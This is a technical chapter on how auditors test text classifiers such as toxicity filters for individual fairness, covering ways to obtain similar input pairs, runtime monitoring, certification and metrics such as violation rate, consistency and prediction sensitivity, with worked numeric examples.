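Once a distance and a radius define which inputs count as similar, an auditor has to obtain pairs of similar inputs and run them through the classifier. The auditor can write the pairs, look for them in existing data, have a program search for pairs that the classifier treats unequally, or collect them from users while the classifier is in use. The source of the pairs affects how to interpret the result. Fifty violations in a random sample of a forum's comments suggest how common the problem is, but a program that searches for violations could find fifty even if they were rare.

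### Written pairs

The easiest method is to fill the gap in a template, such as "We met a ___ couple at the school fair", with each term from a list of group terms. With 1,000 templates and 20 terms, an auditor gets 20,000 comments and 190,000 pairs that differ only in the term. Nobody has to label the comments as toxic or harmless, because the test compares two outputs.

Two papers from 2019 introduced methods of this kind for text classifiers. Garg and colleagues proposed counterfactual token fairness, which measures the gap in a classifier's raw scores when one group's term replaces another's, as Sturman, Joshi and colleagues explain in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (2024). Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell proposed perturbation sensitivity analysis, which takes real sentences that mention a person and replaces the mention with other names. If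 a harmless sentence gets a much higher toxicity score with one name than with the rest, the classifier is reacting to the name.

Real sentences are more varied than templates, but replacing one word can leave them inconsistent. For example, changing only "Muslim" to "Hindu" in "My Muslim friend went to mosque" leaves a Hindu friend going to mosque. Sturman and colleagues therefore had PaLM, an older Google language model, rewrite the whole sentence as "My Hindu friend went to temple". They also used PaLM to write new chatbot prompts, with a version of each prompt for each group. One was a request for a funny meme celebrating a group's culture. A classifier that combined the outputs of three existing safety filters scored this prompt 0.39 for Jewish culture and 0.02 for Catholic culture.

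Some rewrites are asymmetric counterfactuals, which change the meaning. To remove them, Sturman and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, check the rewrites, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. One candidate for removal was "How can I find a cool straight bar?", which came from a question about LGBTQ+ bars and could suggest a wish to exclude people. They removed only 43 of about 16,000 prompts. In Dorner and colleagues' test set, most crowdworkers did not want equal treatment for about a fifth of the pairs. The two collections differ, but a filter that removed so few prompts probably missed some unsuitable swaps. An auditor can detect this problem by reading the pairs that the classifier scores differently and checking whether the higher score often belongs to a comment that really is more hostile.

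Paraphrasing changes a comment's wording but not the group it mentions. The auditor asks a language model to restate the comment in other words or in another dialect. These pairs test whether a filter depends on phrasing, which an identity swap can't reveal because the rest of the sentence stays the same. But the model may soften an insult while rewriting it, and a lower score for the new version would then be correct. Checking that each version entails the other should catch changes in content but can miss changes in tone, so someone should still read a sample of the pairs.

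### Differences that templates create

A template can also produce a gap between groups that would not appear in ordinary text. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) trained ten language models to classify sentences as positive, neutral or negative. They tested the models on three sets of templates, with each template naming one of six racial groups. One set consisted of neutral job descriptions, such as "A {race} cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics".

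On a set of general templates about race, most of the models wrongly classified sentences about white people as negative more often than the average across groups. The pattern also appeared with the other template sets and when the researchers prompted models instead of training them. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Taken at face value, the result would mean that the models are biased against white people about as much as, or more than, against groups that have long faced discrimination.

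Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect the cause is what linguists call markedness. English-language writers often mention a person's race only when the person isn't white, so "Black president" is a more common phrase than "White president". A model would have seen few neutral sentences that call someone white, but the template requires it to classify one. Their experiments don't isolate the cause.

A user who writes "a white cartoonist" will still get the worse output, but this doesn't show that the classifier is harsh on text about white people in general, since most such text never mentions their race. An auditor can check whether mentioning race affects the score by adding a version with no group term. If "a cartoonist" gets a harmless score and both "a Black cartoonist" and "a white cartoonist" get higher ones, part of the effect comes from mentioning race at all. The auditor should also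 be suspicious of a gap that is large in templates but disappears in real comments about the same groups.

### Natural neighbours

An archive of real comments already contains some close pairs. An auditor can find them by computing an embedding for each comment and looking up its nearest neighbours, and then compare the classifier's outputs. Maity (2026) notes in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* that software such as AI Fairness 360 has popularised the method.

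Natural neighbours can reveal a disparity that no template writer would have thought to test, such as one between the supporters of two football clubs, because nobody has to choose the groups in advance. But two real comments usually differ in several ways, and a violation doesn't show which difference caused it. The auditor can follow up by writing pairs that each differ in only one way.

The main weakness is that there may be no neighbours to compare. Suppose a forum has 10,000 comments, and two random comments have a 1 in 100,000 chance of lying within the radius. Then about 500 of the roughly 50 million pairs are close enough. If 100 comments mention Christians and another 100 mention Muslims, they form 10,000 mixed pairs, of which the auditor should expect 0.1 to be close enough at the same rate. Comments about religion are probably closer to each other than random comments are, so the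 true number would be somewhat higher. Still, a group with a tenth as many comments has only about a hundredth as many pairs. Gupta and colleagues observe that most datasets are sparse and that few points fall within the radius of a given input.

Taking each comment's ten nearest neighbours, whatever their distance, always produces pairs. But in a sparse region, those neighbours may be about other subjects, and different outputs for them would not be a violation. The auditor can reveal this problem by reporting the share of each group's comments with at least one neighbour within the radius. If the share is 60 per cent for one group and 5 per cent for another, the audit has hardly tested the second group.

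The set of neighbours can also change while the classifier stays the same. Suppose the tenth-nearest comment to some input is at a distance of 0.30 and the eleventh is at 0.34. If every point moves by up to ε, the distance between two points can change by up to 2ε. The tenth comment can move 2ε further away while the eleventh comes 2ε closer, which reduces the gap between them by 4ε. Maity proves that the ten neighbours stay the same if the original gap is larger than 4ε, which here means every point must move by less than 0.01. A new version of the embedding model could easily move points further than that.

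Replacing one of an input's ten neighbours can change the average difference between its score and theirs by up to 0.1. In Maity's experiments with data on income, bank marketing and reoffending (COMPAS), points in the COMPAS data lost many more neighbours than points in the other two datasets when moved slightly. An auditor can repeat this test by adding small random shifts to the embeddings and searching for neighbours again. If the list of violations changes a lot, the result depends too much on the details of the audit.

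### Searching for violations

A program can search for violations directly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes this task as determining whether any violation exists.

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, give a small hiring network that is useful for seeing how the methods differ. An applicant has an interview score x₁ from 1 to 5, a gender x₂, which is 0 for women and 1 for men, and x₃ years of experience, from 0 to 5. The network's raw output is

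0.2 · max(0, 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2x₃) − max(0, −0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.4x₃)

and the firm hires the applicant if the result is above 0. The 30 combinations of interview score and experience give 30 pairs of a woman and a man who are otherwise alike. In six of these pairs, the two get different decisions, and each time the firm hires the woman and rejects the man.

Random testing picks pairs of inputs at random and compares their outputs. Since one pair in five is a violation here, ten random draws have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on a filter that an auditor can reach only over the internet. But it is slow when violations are rare. If one pair in a million is a violation, the auditor needs about 3 million draws to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

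Gradient-guided testing uses the inside of the classifier to choose where to look. A gradient gives, for each feature, the rate at which a quantity changes as that feature increases. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals*, present an algorithm of this kind called RIFair. It works as follows:

1. Take a person and a counterpart who differs only in a protected attribute, and choose a target decision for each, such as hiring the woman and rejecting the man.
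2. Compute a loss for each of them, which is larger the further the output is from its target, and add the two gradients together.
3. Pick the feature with the largest combined gradient, leaving out the protected attributes.
4. Choose a realistic new value for that feature from a prepared list, and give it to both people.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

The search applies every change to both people, so they still differ only in the protected attribute. In the hiring example, suppose the search starts with a woman and a man who each have an interview score of 3 and three years of experience. Near this point, one more interview point raises both outputs by 0.6, and one more year of experience lowers them by 0.16, so the interview score has the larger gradient. The man's output is further from its target than the woman's, so the search reduces both interview scores.

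| Round | Interview score | Years of experience | Woman's output | Man's output | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 1.32 | 0.72 | Both |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.12 | Both |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.12 | −0.48 | Only the woman |

Earlier tools, such as ADF, EIDIG and DICE, search for pairs with different predictions and ignore which prediction is correct. RIFair uses the correct answers, so it can also search for pairs in which both people get the same wrong decision, which would pass a consistency test. Li and colleagues also compared how easily small changes to the inputs could make seven kinds of network treat similar people differently. These attacks succeeded 8.6 per cent of the time against BERT and 52.3 per cent of the time against a plain transformer, the type of network on which BERT is based. Because an attack changes the inputs in search of a violation, these figures don't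 estimate how often ordinary users meet one.

A search may also find pairs that describe people who don't exist. RIFair's fourth step keeps each value realistic, but the values may not fit together, as with a 20-year-old who has 15 years of work experience. Kim and colleagues tested a network that predicts the credit risk of bank customers. Its inputs can describe more than 435 trillion different people, while the dataset contains 1,000. Their program found 25,963 possible people whose result depended on age, the protected attribute, but probably few of them resemble a real customer.

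For text, RIFair replaces a word with one of its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. These can include the word's opposite, so a replacement may reverse a comment's meaning. It may also make the comment ungrammatical. Someone should read the pairs with the largest gaps in output before the auditor reports them. Li and colleagues add that replacing part of a test set with a few such inputs can noticeably change a model's measured accuracy or fairness. An auditor should therefore not rely on a test set that the developer selected.

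### Monitoring a classifier in use

If the inputs come from real users, the auditor doesn't have to worry about whether they are realistic. Clemont, the monitoring software that Gupta and colleagues released in 2025, stores every input a classifier receives, along with its output, and needs no access to the classifier's internals. When a new input arrives, Clemont searches within a fixed radius for earlier inputs that form a violation with it. If it finds any, it raises an alarm and passes them to a person for review as witnesses. In the school-fair example, the filter might keep the comment about a Christian couple in March and remove the one about a Muslim couple in June. Clemont would raise the alarm in June and show the March comment as the witness.

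Gupta and colleagues tested Clemont's comparison by meaning on images, using a separate embedding model, DINOv2, to turn each image into 384 numbers. Two photographs of a dog can differ in almost every pixel and still have close embeddings, so the monitor can detect when the classifier recognises a dog in only one of them. The embeddings are also much smaller than the images, the largest of which contained about 150,000 numbers.

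The individual fairness experiments compared ordinary networks with networks trained to be fair, using three standard datasets about people and two families of networks from earlier research. The table gives the results for one family, including the share of decisions that raised an alarm. The times are for the simplest search method, which compares each new input with every stored one.

| Dataset | Number of decisions | Alarms, ordinary network | Alarms, network trained to be fair | Search time per decision |
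|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.31 ms |
| Adult income | 48,800 | 23.2% | 2.5% | 0.69 ms |
| COMPAS | 6,200 | 55.4% | 40.6% | 0.31 ms |

Training for fairness reduced the alarms in all three cases but left many in the COMPAS data. In the other family, even the ordinary networks had alarm rates below 2 per cent. For images compared by their embeddings, the search took between 2 and 33 milliseconds per image. Comparing the largest images by their pixels took 0.26 seconds per image and used 64 gigabytes of memory.

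The search becomes slower as the history grows. To speed it up, the program can index the older inputs at regular intervals and compare a new input one by one only with those that have arrived since the last indexing. It can also sort inputs into boxes as wide as the radius. If the radius for age is one year, someone aged 34 and a half goes in the box from 34 to 35, and the program needs to check only that box and the two beside it. This method was the fastest in some tests with 12 features but the slowest for inputs with many dimensions, and text embeddings usually have hundreds. Gupta and colleagues ran their monitors on up to 10.5 million decisions and on classifiers with more than 350 million parameters.

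An alarm rate is hard to compare between systems because it depends on how many earlier decisions are in the history. If a new decision has a 1 in 100,000 chance of conflicting with any given earlier one, the chance of an alarm rises from about 1 per cent after 1,000 decisions to about 63 per cent after 100,000, even if the classifier gets no worse.

A low alarm rate can also be misleading. When Gupta and colleagues corrupted images more severely, the number of violations usually fell. They suspect that the corruption moved the images too far in the embedding space to count as similar to the originals. A text monitor could fail in the same way on heavily misspelled comments, and the drop in alarms would look like an improvement. The operator could check for this by recording how many new inputs have at least one neighbour within the radius.

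Clemont's experiments cover images and tables of personal data, but Gupta and colleagues plan to build monitors for spam filters that would warn users when similar texts receive different verdicts. A forum that used such a monitor would have to keep a record of every decision, whereas a monitor of group fairness can discard individual decisions and keep a few totals. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues think monitoring could in principle support the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires, but they consider the available tools poorly suited to this and offer their own.

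### What the pairs can establish

One pair is enough to prove a violation, however the auditor found it, as long as the two inputs deserve the same output. To estimate how common violations are, the auditor needs a random sample of pairs. If 1,000 random pairs contain no violations, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent. The estimate applies only to the kind of pair that the auditor sampled.

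| Source | What the violation rate describes | What a result of zero means |
|---|---|---|
| Written pairs | The chosen templates and terms | No violations among the texts tested |
| Natural neighbours | Archived comments with a close neighbour | No evidence about isolated comments |
| Search | How easily the program finds violations | The program found none, though some may exist |
| Monitoring | The decisions made so far | No violations yet among users' inputs |

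An auditor can easily prove that a finite list contains no violations by running all 20,000 template comments and checking all 190,000 pairs. When there are too many possible inputs to try, the proof requires formal certification, which calculates limits on the output for a whole range of inputs at once.

The usual method replaces each input with an interval, such as "interview score between 4 and 5", and computes the lowest and highest values each part of the network can take. Kim and colleagues do this separately for women and men in the hiring example. Over all applicants, the women's outputs lie between −0.2 and 2.64 and the men's between −0.8 and 2.37. Both intervals include 0, so they don't yet show whether each woman gets the same decision as her male counterpart.

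The program then splits the applicants by interview score. For scores of 4 and 5, the intervals are 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.0 to 2.36 for men. Both intervals are above 0, so the firm hires all these applicants. This certifies 12 of the 30 pairs without testing any of them individually. Another split certifies the six pairs with an interview score of 3. The remaining 12 pairs include all six violations, so no further splitting could certify the whole network.

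The calculated intervals are often too wide. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a small network whose calculated interval includes −1.8, an output that no input can produce. Intervals that are too wide can prevent the method from certifying a fair network, but they can't cause it to certify an unfair one.

The earlier tool Fairify could certify only networks with up to about 100 neurons, the small calculating units that make up a network. FairQuant analysed a network with 10,000 neurons in 101 seconds. It proved that the network treated 97.6 per cent of possible defendants in the COMPAS data the same whatever their race, and the other 2.4 per cent differently. That network used only six attributes. For a network with 128 neurons and 13 attributes that predicted income, FairQuant certified 19 per cent of possible people and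 left the rest undecided. The difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of neurons.

More recent work also tries to produce networks that are easier to certify. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts training from a network that a program has already verified as fair for every possible input. Ma and colleagues adjust a trained network's weights until they can guarantee equal decisions for everyone similar to a chosen set of people. *NNV3* (2026), a verification tool, certifies one person at a time. For two networks trained on the Adult income data, it proved for 87 to 89 per cent of the people tested that changing only the protected attribute would not change the decision. Each person took under a second to check. The share fell when the proof also had to cover small changes in the other attributes.

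FairQuant's network with 10,000 neurons is still far smaller than a typical text classifier. If its ten layers are equally wide, it has about 9 million weights, while the smaller of the two original BERT models has about 110 million. Text is also harder to describe with intervals, because comments with nearly the same meaning don't form a range between a lowest and a highest value. For a filter the size of BERT, the practical way to prove there are no violations is to run it on every text in a fixed, finite list.

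## Turning pairs into a bias score

After an auditor runs the pairs through a filter, each pair has a distance between its two inputs and a gap between their scores. To compare filters or track one over time, the auditor has to combine these figures into a single number. The usual formulas can give conflicting results, as a small invented sample shows.

| Pair | Straight-line distance | Gap in score | Gap divided by distance |
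|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 |

### Largest ratio, violation rate and mean excess

The largest ratio of gap to distance is 10. This is the smallest constant L for which all three pairs satisfy the Lipschitz condition, and a developer can lower it only by narrowing the gap in the worst pair. But a very close pair can dominate the largest ratio even when no user would notice the difference in scores. Two comments 0.0001 apart with scores of 0.20 and 0.21 have a ratio of 100. The largest ratio also can't fall when the auditor adds pairs, so a filter will usually look worse in an audit of 10,000 pairs than in an audit of 100.

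The violation rate uses a radius and a tolerance:

violation rate = (pairs within the radius whose gap exceeds the tolerance) / (pairs within the radius)

With a radius of 0.15 and a tolerance of 0.10, pairs A and B qualify and only A is a violation, so the rate is 50 per cent. The rate is easy to explain, but it counts a gap of 0.11 the same as a gap of 0.90. A developer could lower it by reducing the gaps just above the tolerance without changing the largest ones.

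The mean excess measures how far the gaps go beyond the tolerance:

mean excess = average of max(0, gap − tolerance), over the pairs within the radius

Pair A exceeds the tolerance by 0.40 and pair B doesn't exceed it, so the mean excess is 0.20. Reducing a large gap improves this score even if the pair remains a violation. But the average can be the same for a few severe cases as for many mild ones. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, give the example of a model whose responses are rated 0 out of 10 for bias half the time and 10 the other half. Its average is the same as that of a model always rated 5, so they preferred to count the share of biased responses.

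An auditor should publish both the violation rate and the mean excess, because neither alone shows how many gaps exceed the tolerance and by how much. Suppose each of two filters has 100 pairs within the radius. In the first filter, 10 gaps exceed the tolerance by 0.50, and in the second, 50 gaps exceed it by 0.10. The mean excess over all 100 pairs is 0.05 for both, but the violation rates are 10 and 50 per cent. The root mean square excess is 0.16 for the first filter and 0.07 for the second, because squaring gives large excesses more weight. Which filter is worse depends on whether the auditor cares more about how many comments the problem affects or how badly it affects them.

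All these scores depend on the scale of the distances. If every distance in the sample doubles and every prediction stays the same, the results are:

| | Original distances | Doubled distances |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs within the radius | 2 | 1 |
| Violation rate | 50% | 100% |
| Mean excess | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Largest ratio | 10 | 5 |

Pair B, the only acceptable pair within the radius, has moved out of it. The filter now looks twice as bad on two scores and twice as good on the third. An auditor can protect the rate and the excess by defining the radius as a percentile, such as the distance within which the closest 1 per cent of random pairs fall. Doubling every distance then doubles the radius too, so the same pairs qualify. This doesn't help if a new embedding model stretches some distances more than others.

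### Comparing a comment with its neighbours

Another family of scores compares each comment with the comments around it. The best known is the consistency score, which the software package fairdo attributes to Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*. They trained a model to describe people in a way that would support group and individual fairness together. The score is

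consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − average of ŷⱼ over the k nearest neighbours of i|

where n is the number of comments and ŷ is the decision, 1 for "remove" and 0 for "keep". If a filter removes a comment but only one of its five nearest neighbours, that comment adds 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 to the sum. AIF360's *consistency_score* function uses five neighbours unless the auditor chooses another number.

A filter that treats every comment the same gets a perfect score of 1. A filter that removes comments at random also scores well if it removes few of them. If p is the share it removes, its expected consistency is 1 − 2p(1 − p), which is 0.98 when p is 1 per cent and 0.50 when p is 50 per cent. On a forum with little abuse, a score of 0.98 may therefore be no better than random removal would achieve, so the auditor should publish the expected score for random removal beside the filter's own. The auditor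 can also use the same function to compute the consistency of the human labels. If similar comments often have different labels, even a filter that matched every label would score below 1.

The auditor should also check whether the software counts each comment as its own nearest neighbour. With k = 5, that would leave four real neighbours and shrink every difference by a fifth.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues report a concern that Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu raised in 2025, which is that the averaging can conceal unfairness to individuals. Waller and colleagues keep a separate figure for each person:

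cᵢ = 1 − |ŷᵢ − average of ŷⱼ over the k nearest neighbours of i|

For a yes-or-no decision, cᵢ is the share of neighbours who got the same decision. The auditor can count the people whose cᵢ is at least 0.5. Suppose 95 of 100 people match all five of their neighbours and the other five match none. The mean is 0.95, the same as if 75 people matched all five neighbours and 25 matched four, but the count is 95 in the first case and 100 in the second.

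Zhao and Ng's *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* calculates these figures for a network that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. The mean consistency with five neighbours was 0.89, but about 9 per cent of people got a different prediction from most of their neighbours. For a network trained on the COMPAS data, using 15 neighbours instead of five lowered the mean from 0.88 to 0.83, even though the predictions were the same.

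Zhao and Ng propose a score of their own that uses probabilities and gives closer neighbours more weight:

residualᵢ = f(xᵢ) − Σ Pᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here f(x) is the score, and the weights Pᵢⱼ add up to 1 and are zero beyond a chosen radius. Suppose a comment with a score of 0.70 has a close neighbour with a score of 0.20 and a weight of 0.75, and a more distant one with a score of 0.60 and a weight of 0.25. The neighbours' weighted average is 0.30, so the residual is 0.40. In the main experiments, though, a neighbour at the edge of the radius got 97.5 per cent of the weight of one at distance zero, so the weighted average was almost a plain average.

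If all pairs within the radius satisfy the Lipschitz condition with constant L, no residual can be larger than L times the radius. The reverse doesn't hold, because differences in opposite directions cancel. Zhao and Ng illustrate this with a comment whose score is always 0.5:

| Neighbours' scores | Residual, ignoring its sign | Mean gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
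| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.5, 0.5 and 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The second row could easily occur in an audit of a toxicity filter. A sentence that mentions no religion scores 0.5, its Christian version scores 0 and its Muslim version scores 1. The first sentence has a residual of zero. If all three are neighbours, the other two each have a residual of 0.75, so an auditor who reads every residual will find the problem, but one who looks up only the first sentence won't. Cancellation can't happen with yes-or-no decisions, because a decision of 0 or 1 can't lie between a 0 and a 1. For scores, the mean gap avoids cancellation, and Zhao and Ng report it as a check on their own figure.

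Isolated inputs, which have no neighbours but themselves, also get a residual of zero, because the method compares their scores only with themselves. In a small dataset on patients' survival, about a quarter of the test patients were isolated. If 30 per cent of the other patients had a large residual, including the isolated ones would lower that share to 22.5 per cent. Zhao and Ng therefore publish the share of inputs that have a neighbour, along with results for those inputs alone.

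Raising a classifier's score can make it less useful. When Zhao and Ng trained the COMPAS network with an increasingly heavy penalty on residuals, its mean consistency rose from 0.88 to 0.99. Over the same range, the chance that it scored a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender fell from 67 to 62 per cent, where guessing gives 50. A report of any of these scores should also include a measure of accuracy.

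The per-person figures also differ in whom they rank as most inconsistently treated. Before any penalty was applied, the rankings by residual and by cᵢ had a correlation of about 0.26 on the income data and about zero on COMPAS. One person in the income data got the same decision as all five nearest neighbours but had a larger residual than 99.7 per cent of people. Both scores improved as the penalty increased, so an operator could use either to track a model's overall progress, but the choice of score would change which people were selected for human review.

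### Sensitivity around a single input

Prediction sensitivity doesn't need a second input, because it measures how steeply the output changes around the first one. Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, define it as

P = wᵀ J v

J is a table with a row for each category and a column for each number in the embeddings of the comment's words. Each entry is the rate at which the category's probability changes as that number increases, ignoring the sign. The weights w set how much each category counts, and the weights v set how much each embedding number counts. Each set of weights sums to 1.

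Suppose for simplicity that each word of a three-word comment is represented by a single number, and that the toxicity score changes at rates of 0.1, 2.0 and 0.3 as these numbers increase. The probability of "harmless" changes at the same rates in the opposite direction, so giving the two categories equal weight doesn't change the rates. If only the second word refers to a group, v is (0, 1, 0) and P is 2.0. With equal weight on all three words, P is 0.8, which measures sensitivity to wording in general.

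Krishna and colleagues choose v in two ways. One gives weight only to words on a list of gendered terms. The other trains a second classifier to predict the gender associated with a text and gives more weight to the words that most affect the prediction. This second method can pick up words such as "volleyball", which wouldn't be on a list of gendered terms but may be associated with women in the training data. Krishna and colleagues tested both methods on toxic comments and professional biographies, and asked people whether each classifier's output seemed biased. Prediction sensitivity agreed with people's answers significantly better than an earlier measure based on swapping terms.

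If a classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L, P can't exceed L, but a low P guarantees much less than the condition does. *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning* (2020) warns that sensitivity can be very low at one input and very high at a slightly different one. A gradient describes only tiny movements of the embedding, and replacing a word moves it a long way. Suppose a filter's final layer totals −6 for some comment and converts this to a score of 0.0025. The conversion curve is so flat there that raising the total by 0.1 adds less than 0.0003 to the score. If replacing the group term raises the total by 7, the score rises to 0.73.

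*Prediction Sensitivity* (2022) recommends the measure for classifiers already in use. The operator can compute it for each new input without knowing the correct answer or the person's protected attribute, and investigate any prediction whose sensitivity is far above the usual level. But computing it requires access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor can't do it without the operator's cooperation. Like embedding distance, P changes when a developer rescales the embeddings, even if every score stays the same.

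An auditor who can see only the outputs can sample small changes instead. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, do this for language models that grade the answers of other models. They keep a batch of answers fixed, have a program change the formatting or wording at random, and measure how much the grades move. For a single score, their measure is

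sensitivity = √(average of (original score − new score)²)

Suppose an auditor paraphrases a comment ten times, and the filter's score changes by 0.02 nine times and by 0.50 once. The sensitivity is 0.16, while the average change is only 0.07. The sensitivity also limits how often large changes can happen, because the share of changes greater than t can't exceed (sensitivity / t)². For changes above 0.40, that limit is about 16 per cent, and the true share is 10 per cent.

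Feuer and colleagues then shrink the grades towards a central value and add random noise, so that a random change of the chosen kind will rarely move them by more than a set tolerance. This guarantee covers the fixed batch and the kind of change they sampled, plus other changes whose effect is no larger. An auditor who samples only paraphrases therefore gets no guarantee about changes of dialect, which may have a larger effect. With four older language models as judges, the adjusted grades had a correlation of 61 to 99 per cent with the original rankings.

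The noise contributes nothing to the stability, since the proof holds for any amount below a maximum, including almost none. Stable grades depend on low sensitivity, which the shrinking reduces further. In a toxicity filter, shrinking could be misleading. If an operator moves every score halfway towards 0.5, the two school-fair comments go from 0.20 and 0.70 to 0.35 and 0.60. The gap is half as large, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the filter still keeps the first comment and removes the second. In the sample of three pairs, the same adjustment would reduce the mean excess from 0.20 to 0.075. An auditor should therefore compute the violation rate for decisions as well as for scores.

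### When each model sets its own tolerance

A developer can also unintentionally improve a filter's score by stretching its embedding space. In *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, Ding, Song and colleagues (2026) call this threshold confounding. It happens when the auditor derives the tolerance from distances in the audited model's own embedding space, so a model that spreads its embeddings further apart gets a looser tolerance.

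Suppose the auditor counts all three pairs in the sample and sets the tolerance to their average distance, 0.117. The gaps of 0.50 and 0.30 exceed it by 0.383 and 0.183, so the mean excess across all three pairs is 0.19. If the model's distances double, the tolerance becomes 0.233 and the mean excess falls to 0.11. The model looks much fairer, but its predictions haven't changed. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 doesn't prevent this, because training can still spread their directions apart. Ding and colleagues found the problem even with cosine distances, which ignore length.

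The remedy is to choose one tolerance from a reference model before the comparison and use it for every model, with the same sampled pairs. Ding and colleagues suggest an optional method in which the auditor sorts the distances of, say, 99 reference pairs from smallest to largest and takes the 95th as the tolerance. A new reference pair then has at most a 5 per cent chance of being further apart. This method treats a distance between inputs as if it were a difference in outputs, which is hard to justify for a toxicity filter. The tolerance has a clearer meaning if the auditor asks people what gap in score they would accept, as Shah did with COMPAS data.

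Ding and colleagues tested networks that each perform several tasks, such as predicting whether a hospital patient will die and how long the patient will stay. On one hospital dataset, the tolerances that four models set for themselves ranged from 0.275 to 0.416, so the most generous was 1.51 times the strictest. On a second dataset, they ranked seven training methods by mean excess, first with each model's own tolerance and then with a shared one. These are the four for which they give details:

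| Training method | Rank with own tolerance | Rank with shared tolerance | Mean excess with shared tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATS | 7 | 1 | 0.300 |
| FairGrad | 1 | 2 | 0.307 |
| GradNorm | 6 | 3 | 0.307 |
| ReLiF | 5 | 5 | 0.316 |

CATS moved from last to first, while ReLiF, which Ding and colleagues designed, stayed fifth. The tolerance clearly decided the old ranking, but the new one isn't secure either. It rests on three runs per method, and CATS leads by only 0.007, about as much as its own results varied between runs, so the data can't establish which method is best.

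They also prove that changing the tolerance by some amount changes the mean excess by at most that amount. Two models therefore keep their order under their own tolerances if the gap between their mean excesses under a shared tolerance is larger than the sum of the differences between their own tolerances and the shared one. For example, if the mean excesses are 0.30 and 0.20 and the tolerances differ from the shared one by 0.04 and 0.03, the order can't reverse, because the gap of 0.10 is larger than the combined difference of 0.07.

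These experiments compare randomly chosen patients across different tasks, for instance one patient's risk of death with another's predicted length of stay, so they don't show whether any of the models treats similar patients unequally. They also include no text classifiers. But the problem comes from the arithmetic, so it would affect any text audit that takes its tolerance from the filter's own embedding.

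Even a shared tolerance has to be chosen, and the choice can affect how methods rank. On the first hospital dataset, GradNorm had the lowest mean excess at all five tolerances tried, from 0.15 to 0.45. FairGrad was ahead of ordinary training by 0.001 at the strictest tolerance but behind by 0.007 at the loosest. Publishing results at several tolerances lets readers see which rankings hold throughout.

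### How certain the score is

A hundred comments form 4,950 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent. Each comment belongs to 99 of them, so one comment with an odd score could produce 99 violations, or 2 per cent of all pairs. The auditor should therefore sample whole comments rather than pairs when calculating a margin of error.

The bootstrap is one way to estimate the uncertainty in the violation rate. A program draws 100 comments at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and computes the violation rate for the pairs they form, leaving out any pair that consists of a comment and its own copy. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the range of the middle 95 per cent of the results is an approximate confidence interval.

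For written pairs, the unit of observation is the template. Suppose 50 templates with ten identity swaps each give 500 pairs, of which 20 per cent are violations. If the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points. If the filter reacts to all ten swaps of a template in the same way, the auditor effectively has 50 independent observations, and the margin is about 11 points. Adding swaps to the same templates would hardly reduce the margin, but writing new templates would.

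The largest ratio in a sample is only a lower limit on the worst case, because the filter may produce a much larger ratio on an untested pair. The bootstrap can't provide an upper limit, because no resample can contain a ratio larger than the largest one in the original sample.

A violation rate estimated from a small sample is unreliable even when the pairs are independent. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticises audits that compare a single estimate with a fixed threshold, because a small group can cross the threshold by chance. Its method uses a standard approximation for large groups and a Bayesian calculation for very small ones. The method is for group statistics, but violation rates have the same problem. If 2 of 10 pairs are violations, and the auditor starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, there is a 95 per cent probability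 that the true rate is between 6 and 52 per cent. With 200 violations in 1,000 pairs, the range is about 17.5 to 22.5 per cent. If the auditor's rule is to fail any filter with a rate above 15 per cent, the 1,000 pairs are enough evidence to fail this one, but the 10 pairs are not.

An auditor can also run a formal test. *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* (2020) and *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) develop one that uses the correct answers. For each input, a program follows the gradient towards a similar input on which the classifier does worse, and then compares the losses:

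audit value = average of (loss on the similar input / loss on the original input)

A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer. If the "Christian" comment from the school fair is the original, the filter gives "harmless" a probability of 0.80, so the loss is 0.22. For the "Muslim" version, the probability is 0.30 and the loss is 1.20. The ratio of the second loss to the first is 5.4. Unlike a plain gap in score, this ratio shows which of the two outputs is worse.

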